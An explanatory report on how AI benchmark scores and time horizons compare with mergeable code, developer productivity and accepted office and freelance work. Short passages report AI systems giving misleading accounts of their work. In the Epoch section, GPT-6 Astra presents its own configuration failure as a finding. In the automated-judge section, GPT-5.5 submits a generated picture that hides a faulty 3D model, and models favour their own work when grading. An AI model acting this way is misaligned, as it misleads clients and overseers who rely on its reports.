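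A linear rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Progress can therefore look steady on a graph of the index and explosive on a graph of horizons, even though the two measures agree closely. For models left out of the fit, the index predicted 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average, although SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

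### Objections to the two measures

The logistic curve, which the researchers chose mainly for its simplicity, determines which score gains count as equal on the index. On every benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same improvement as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch one part of the scale and compress another. This would rarely change which of two models ranks higher, but it could change whether progress appears to have accelerated, because measuring acceleration requires comparing gains at different points on the scale.

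METR's time horizons, which measure task difficulty by how long the tasks take humans, also show faster growth since 2024. This is some evidence that the acceleration is real, but the two measures are not fully independent. They cover many of the same models, and both use tests built around what current models can almost do. A change in how researchers design tests could therefore look like a change in AI capability on both measures.

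On a time-horizon scale, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks counts as one doubling, and so does going from one week to two. Whether those improvements are equally large is also a matter of judgement. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That is a good reason to use the trend for short forecasts, but it doesn't mean each doubling matters equally for employment.

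Both measures are also less accurate at the top of the scale, where people most want to use them. The paper placed its hardest benchmarks well above the best models of late 2025, but warned that it had probably overestimated their difficulty because so few models had scored well on them. Less than a year later, according to OpenAI, Astra had saturated one of those benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4. Without a steady supply of harder tests, the index would saturate like the benchmarks it combines.

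The index also inherits the flaws of its benchmarks, including faulty tasks. Developers can choose which results to publish or train their models towards popular tests. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but this does not correct for training towards a benchmark. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train towards benchmarks more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the best closed ones than their index scores indicate.

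A weakness of time horizons is that they depend on how long tasks take humans, which METR had measured for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the rest. Time horizons also depend on which tasks are chosen. When METR enlarged the set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The confidence intervals overlap, so either figure could be right, but they would produce very different forecasts for several years ahead.

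Critics also object that an employer can't do much with a system that fails half the time. METR replies that horizons for 80% success are shorter but have grown at a similar rate, and it expects the same at higher reliability. It hasn't measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more short tasks and be very sensitive to broken tasks.

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. It measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the project, such as new hires, and an employee who knows the project may be much faster. Its tasks come mainly from three technical fields. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Models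 did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they did much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

METR's latest update, published in November 2026, tries to measure some of this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new tests of abilities needed for AI research, which they say are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models were weaker where the work required judgement. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

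## From passing tests to usable code

Software is the best field in which to compare benchmark scores with finished work. Researchers can run code through a project's tests, ask its maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes to accept) to review the same code, and then see how much of the extra code reaches users. This comparison matters to buyers who rely on benchmarks. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that benchmark scores were routinely used in choosing a model, and imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team based on it.

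### Tests and reviewers judging the same code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first comparison using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone in a basic scaffold, passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge into the project without further work.

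Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not perform its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of them, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent. So a model can have an acceptance rate of zero and still have done most of the work. The estimate is rough because the reviewers did not maintain these two projects, and both have unusually high standards.

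In a larger study the next year, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and would have merged 68% of them, although the projects had once accepted them all.

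METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose solutions maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were 24.2 points lower than the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
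| Solution passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge the solution | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge it, adjusted for the human rate | 33% |

Maintainers would thus have merged about four in ten of the solutions that passed, compared with about seven in ten of the human fixes.

METR made the review easier on the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But each model had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also assumed that solutions that failed the tests were bad. In a check of 27 tasks, the tests had wrongly rejected a good solution on only one, but OpenAI's audit suggests that over-strict tests are more common than that. If so,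 the true gap is somewhat smaller.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Whether a solution needs repairs or eventually gets merged doesn't show whether it saved time, but a randomised trial can measure that directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, lasting about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

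Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time, including time spent on revisions after review:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

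The gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them. But Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not hold for other programmers or later models. The programmers in the study knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI tool to add.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that AI changed the time programmers took by −18% for the returning group (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new group (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes people who have since quoted the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, although METR itself considers the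 data unreliable.

The trial ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Time records also became less accurate because people worked on other things while they waited for an agent to finish.

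If programmers withhold the tasks AI helps with most, the trial will underestimate the time saved. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but cannot tell by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and programmers, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The same bias may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

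METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anybody to give up AI. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. But a computer can measure how fast a program runs, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the resulting code was fit to merge.

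### From code written to software released

Field studies cover far more programmers than METR's trials, but their estimates depend on finding fair comparison groups. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers from one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

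| Stage of production | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The table's figures are averages of each person's percentage change, so people who had written little code before count as much as full-time professionals. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of people and by 62% among the most active quarter. The table therefore overstates the growth in total output.

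Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. To see what this implies, suppose that code and effort have equal weight at one stage and both start at 1:

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

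If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. Any further growth has to come from more or faster human work, or from AI taking over some of that work.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern inside 718 companies, using records from the analytics firm Jellyfish. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the companies completed and put into use only slightly more work items, and the increase was not statistically significant. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the items had become bigger, which would have hidden real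 growth.

Longer reviews seem to have offset much of the gain. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. Evidence on defects that reach users is more limited. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an article updated in October 2026, cites research by DORA, a Google programme that studies software delivery, that links AI adoption to faster delivery but less stable software. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from the use of new apps. In four large app marketplaces, they found that total use of apps in the first three months after launch had not increased, even though most of the marketplaces were receiving more new apps. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

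At AI companies, the gains look much larger. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate these times, so they may be off. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Even this favourable reading does not imply that useful work increased eightfold.

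A merge is also becoming a less reliable sign that a person found the code acceptable. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* sampled 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026 and found that 44% had no human reviewer on GitHub. Skipping human review can speed up a company's releases, but the company may discover defects later.

### Benchmarks for mergeable and private code

Several companies have tried to build benchmarks with standards closer to an employer's. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses tasks written by more than 20 experienced open-source programmers, who spent over 40 hours on each one. They set criteria for correctness and design. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking, and otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with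 42.8%. Because solutions can earn partial credit, these scores are not acceptance rates.

Cognition sells Devin, an AI coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which qualities people value in an agent. This is a reason for some caution about its choice of criteria, though writing them with the projects' maintainers is a sensible safeguard.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from companies. Models are unlikely to have seen the solutions, which removes a major problem with SWE-bench. In one task, a billing service is issuing every invoice without tax. The agent has to fix this for businesses that set their own rate, need a rate from an outside tax service or collect no tax, without taxing exempt customers. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of tasks on average and Astra 33.8%.

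Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and every model attempted each one eight times. Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Astra amounts to four more successful runs out of 80. Repeating the same ten tasks also provides little evidence of how models would do on others. If success were equally likely on every task, the standard error of Fable 5.1's score would be about 5 points, but if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, it would be about 15. Specific Labs builds benchmarks from private code, so it benefits if customers think public ones are inadequate. The Real-SWE scores are better evidence that leading models still fail at some real company work than of how often they fail.

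### Why working code falls short

Unstated requirements are one cause of the gap. Employers rarely write down everything they want, and they expect programmers to work out the rest from the existing code. Cognition gives the example of a request to fix a bug that also occurs in a similar part of the program. A thorough programmer fixes both occurrences, but a solution that fixes only the reported one will pass a test written for it. According to Cognition, current models are very good at following detailed specifications but much weaker when they have to infer what the user wants.

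Code can meet every requirement and still be long-winded, hard to maintain or inconsistent with the rest of the project. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers gave poor code quality as the main reason for some rejections, and broken features or damage to other code as the main reason for others. Quality problems are often easy to fix one at a time, but they add up. All 15 solutions that METR reviewed in 2025 had at least three kinds of fault.

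The size of the change and of the codebase probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker. In METR's 2025 comparison, the human fixes averaged more than 500 changed lines, and reviewers accepted none of the AI solutions. In the 2026 study, the human fixes averaged about 17 lines, and reviewers accepted some of the AI solutions. This is consistent with larger changes giving a model more chances to make mistakes, but the 2026 study also used newer models, different reviewers and more lenient rules. In the randomised trial, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, but the programmers also knew them unusually well, so the slowdown can't be attributed to size alone.

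Reviewing AI's code would still take time even if it were as good as a person's, because somebody has to understand a change before taking responsibility for it. When programmers submit 23% more pull requests, reviewers have 23% more to read. Better models can reduce review time by making fewer mistakes, but only if reviewers trust them enough to check less, or trust another AI system to do the checking.

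### Does the gap stay the same as models improve?

If maintainers always accepted the same percentage of solutions that pass the tests, scores would overstate how much usable code models write, but forecasters could correct for that, and the scores would still show how fast the amount was growing. If the percentage changed from one generation of models to the next, the trend in scores would also be misleading.

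METR found that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. A constant percentage discount would also widen the gap in points, because 60% of a rising score gains fewer points than the score itself. Without the adjustment for human fixes, METR gives a difference of 15.5 points a year. Together, the two differences imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Adjusted acceptance therefore kept up in proportion, gaining about 66% as many points as test scores while its average level was 58% of theirs.

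At 18 points a year, acceptance would take about 16 months to rise by the 24 points that separated it from the test scores. This is a rough estimate, based on only five models, of how far SWE-bench Verified scores were ahead of mergeable code in 2024 and 2025. The 9.6-point difference has a standard error of 5.5, and it falls to 4.1 if GPT-5 is left out. Acceptance rose faster than test scores on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but more slowly on the other two projects.

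Individual models also differ widely. METR converted both measures into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstate the horizon about twofold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sixfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and twentyfold for GPT-5. METR warns that SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for precise estimates, and is confident only that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot. Still, correcting one model's horizon by the factor found for another could give a badly wrong estimate.

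The kinds of fault also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers more often found that its passing solutions did not work. Opus 4 passed more tests still, but maintainers accepted few more of its solutions. Many tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests now had working solutions with poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality, and acceptance rose.

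FrontierCode gives a more recent comparison, though both of its versions test more than whether code works. Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on the harder version 2.0, while that of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Version 2.0 has larger tasks as well as stricter criteria, so code quality doesn't explain the whole difference. The results suggest that weaker models lose more than leading ones as standards rise, which is a problem for firms that choose a cheaper model because its scores on an easier benchmark look close enough.

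Training methods could widen the gap between passing tests and writing usable code. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use where success is ill-defined. If developers train mainly on automatic tests, test scores are therefore likely to improve faster than judgement or maintainability. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that the gap could instead narrow if AI systems learn to judge documentation and code quality well, because developers could then train models on those too.

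The gap between code written and software released seems to have grown as tools improved. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so the gain in releases was 28% as large as the gain in commits. For agents that work alongside the programmer, the gains were 109% and 20%, and the ratio fell to 18%. A forecast of released software based on the growth in commits would therefore have been too high, even if all the new code had been good enough to merge.

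## From exam scores to finished office and freelance work

Most office work has no automatic tests, so a client or manager looks at the slides, budget or floor plan and decides whether to accept the work. Since autumn 2025, researchers have built four benchmarks from real work of this kind. Results range from near parity with professionals to almost complete failure, mostly because the benchmarks cover different kinds of work and define success differently.

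### Four tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from models and professionals. A model succeeds when the expert rates its work at least as good as the professional's. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because xAI's Grok sometimes included its own name in its work.

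Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 finished freelance projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the site Upwork, together with their briefs and input files. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. They took people 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) and had a median price of $200. Three evaluators vote on whether the AI's work both meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and would be acceptable to a reasonable client. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

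*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, based on projects that professionals had already completed. An agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software, and scripts compare its output with an expert's. The full-pass rate counts only tasks with full credit, while a separate average score includes partial credit. Under the most common scoring method, an agent gets zero on a task if its output fails a basic condition, such as the requirement that a machining tool not hit anything along its path.

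The Epoch Automation Reports test whether AI could do the jobs of people at Epoch AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each score is the share of items that a model's work meets on a rubric for human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI.

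| Test | Who judges | Standard of success | Best score at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, autumn 2025) | None in OpenAI's September 2026 results |
| Remote Labor Index | Three evaluators, by majority | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
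| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly scripts | Full credit | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 45.9% on a revised set (Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | People, using a rubric | Every item met | 65% of items (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | 82% of items (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The percentages in the table aren't comparable across rows. Epoch AI's figures measure how much of the rubric a model satisfies, and no model has yet done any of the current tasks to the required standard.

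### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagreed

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other. GDPval appeared to show AI approaching professional quality, while the Remote Labor Index showed it failing at least 97% of projects. Both benchmarks tested several of the same models, so differences between models do not explain the gap. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, or four out of 240.

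The definition of success doesn't explain much of the gap either. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count equally good work as a success. GDPval is arguably harsher on work that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and preferred the model's version in 23% of cases. If those ratings are typical, at most about 18% of all GPT-5's GDPval deliverables were unfit for use.

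Most failures on the freelance projects fell far short of acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing or incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent supplied an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others produced houses whose appearance changed between views, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketches.

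The kind of work is therefore the most convincing explanation. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents from written instructions and supplied files, which suits language models. Many of the freelance projects require a model to build something visual in specialist software, look at the result and fix what is wrong. This explanation also fits the agents' successes in some report writing, interactive charts, logos and sound editing, which required less visual checking.

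Each team's exclusions widened the gap. GDPval excludes work that depends on proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. Including such work would probably lower the scores. The Remote Labor Index excludes back-end software development because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser. Including it would probably raise the automation rate, since software is one of AI's strongest fields. Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that need discussion with a client.

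GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues tried shorter versions, 42% as long on average, that left out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who gives short instructions will probably get worse results than the main GDPval score suggests.

The longer duration of the freelance projects explains less than it seems to. On GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks that take people under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. But *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's update on the Remote Labor Index, reports that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. A professional can quickly transcribe music that current models can't, while a model may need only minutes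 to make digital art that takes a person hours.

This is also a reason for caution about METR's time horizons, which are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption works well for software, and it may work for office documents, where a longer task often involves more of the same work. But across a mix of animation, music, design and coding projects, the type of project appears to matter more than how long it takes a person.

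### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index had risen more than sixfold. Evaluators accepted 38 of Claude Fable 5's projects (15.8%), 20 of Claude Opus 4.8's (8.3%) and 15 of GPT-5.5's (6.3%). Claude Opus 4.6 had set the previous record of 4.17%.

The testers had also greatly improved the models' setup. They ran the new models in their developers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each model had a Linux computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when needed. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and criticising the work, and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

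The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with a mean human price of $633. Actual spending was lower, because the testers set the limit high enough that most projects would not reach it. A business would also choose the projects that AI does best instead of attempting all 240.

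The Center for AI Safety compared the new results with scores that older models had achieved in older setups, so the rise reflects both better models and better setups. The gap of 18 projects between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is stronger evidence that the models themselves improved. Both used Claude Code, though with different budgets, and the gap is larger than chance would normally produce.

In log-odds, the record rose from −3.66 to −1.67 in about nine months, or 0.22 a month, with a standard error of about 0.05. This is close to the adjusted speed of 0.21 on SWE-bench Verified, so it isn't evidence that AI is improving much more slowly at finished freelance work than at the tasks on older benchmarks. The best systems' first scores were much lower on this test. If they kept improving at the same speed, they would complete half the projects by about March 2027, but that forecast would be too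 optimistic if much of the rise came from a one-off improvement in the setup.

### Full passes and partial credit

Scores on Agents' Last Exam can be much higher than the share of tasks a model fully passes, because they include partial credit. OpenAI's September 2026 results listed GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% without saying that this included partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard, gives the same 59.3% beside a full-pass rate of 34.2%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.6% and fully passed 30.6% of tasks, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

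The benchmark's organisers later replaced the public tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has the newer results:

| Model | Version | Full-pass rate | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.1 | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
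| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Astra's full-pass rate is 8.4 points higher on version 1.1 than on version 1, and Opus 5.5's is 5.2 points higher. The best score on version 1.1 is 7.7 points above the best on version 1, mostly because the tasks changed. On the same 122 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by only 2.5 points, or three tasks.

Even so, full-pass rates have clearly risen since Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% of tasks in Codex. It passed 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of a middle tier that covers every field, and none of the 38 hardest tasks. No system passed more than one of the hardest tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gives higher figures, 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest tier, from a version of the paper that the researchers have since revised.

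The same system scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work at the command line. It passed only 23.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that need no graphical desktop, so difficulty with windows and menus can't fully explain the low scores. Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents often wrote makeshift scripts where a professional would use the field's own software.

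Agents' Last Exam grades work with scripts, which is cheaper than grading the other tests but limits the kinds of work it can include. It would exclude designing a game with monsters, because nobody could write an objective check for that, but would allow reproducing an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. Passing such tasks is good evidence of technical skill, but weaker evidence that a model can decide what a client would like. Scripts can also reject valid alternative solutions, as SWE-bench's tests did, although expert reviewers check that each task's tolerances are reasonable.

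### One employer's standard

Epoch AI's tasks come closest to showing a manager whether AI could do this week's work. In an early attempt in 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own job to AI, which failed every task he gave it. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Scores were higher on the larger set of tasks from October, but the conclusion was the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the rubric items on average, and Hong and colleagues argue that this does not put them 65% of the way to automation. The remaining items may be the hardest, and a few serious faults can make the rest of the work useless. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which made the report wrong even if most of the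 experiment was competent.

In November, Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

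A buyer relying on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either model. The 17-point gap is a good reason to try models on a sample of one's own work, but it comes from one organisation and a small set of tasks, so another employer might find a different gap or the opposite ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch AI found that this was not true of its own work, though it may be true of some industries and documents.

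Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why no model has fully succeeded at any of them. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates charting in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the benchmark will continue to show no finished tasks even as AI takes over more of the organisation's work. A count of removed tasks would be a useful second measure.

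### The limits of automated judges

People need a long time to grade this work. A GDPval comparison takes more than an hour, so researchers would like AI to do it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The testers adjusted its threshold until its results matched the 3.3% that people had accepted from four earlier models. They then tried it on two newer ones:

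| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The automated judge still ranked the models well, with a correlation of 0.90 with the human evaluators' ranking, but it greatly exaggerated the speed of progress. Opus 4.8's true acceptance rate was 2.5 times the 3.3% for earlier models, while the judge's estimate was 5.7 times that figure. Dividing future results by two or three wouldn't safely correct for this, because the judge didn't overestimate the older models and the size of its error may change again.

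A judge with weak computer skills can miss the same faults as the worker. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its 3D model. The model was untextured and misshapen, but a judge had to open the 3D file to discover this. Newer systems may produce more work that looks right but has hidden faults, which would explain why a judge calibrated on older systems became too generous.

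An automated grader can agree with people on most individual cases and still have this kind of bias. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. If the grader's mistakes mostly favour one model, that model's total will still be too high. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a particular risk when a model grades itself or a closely related model.

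High agreement between human evaluators can also be misleading. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The actual evaluators gave written reasons and the faults were often obvious, so there is no reason to think they were guessing, but agreement will be better evidence of their reliability when many more projects are borderline. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

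### The arithmetic of acceptance

A client may reject a whole project over one serious fault. Suppose a job has n parts, all of which must be right, and the AI gets each part right with probability p. If success on one part is independent of success on the others,

chance of acceptable work = pⁿ

If a job has ten parts that must all be right, and errors are independent, 90% reliability on each part produces acceptable work only 35% of the time. Raising reliability to 98% more than doubles that share, to 82%.

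The next table starts at 50% reliability and assumes that the log-odds of getting each part right rise by 0.2 a month, about the rate seen on several of the benchmarks discussed earlier.

| Month | Chance that one part is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 83% | 16% |
| 12 | 92% | 42% |
| 16 | 96% | 67% |
| 20 | 98% | 83% |

In the first four months, scores on a benchmark of separate parts would rise 19 points, while acceptable work would rise by about two. Between months 8 and 12, benchmark scores would rise only nine points and acceptable work would rise 26. A test of the parts can therefore approach saturation just as finished work starts to improve quickly. People who looked only at finished work in month 4 would underestimate the later improvement, while relying only on the benchmark would lead them to expect the effects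 too early.

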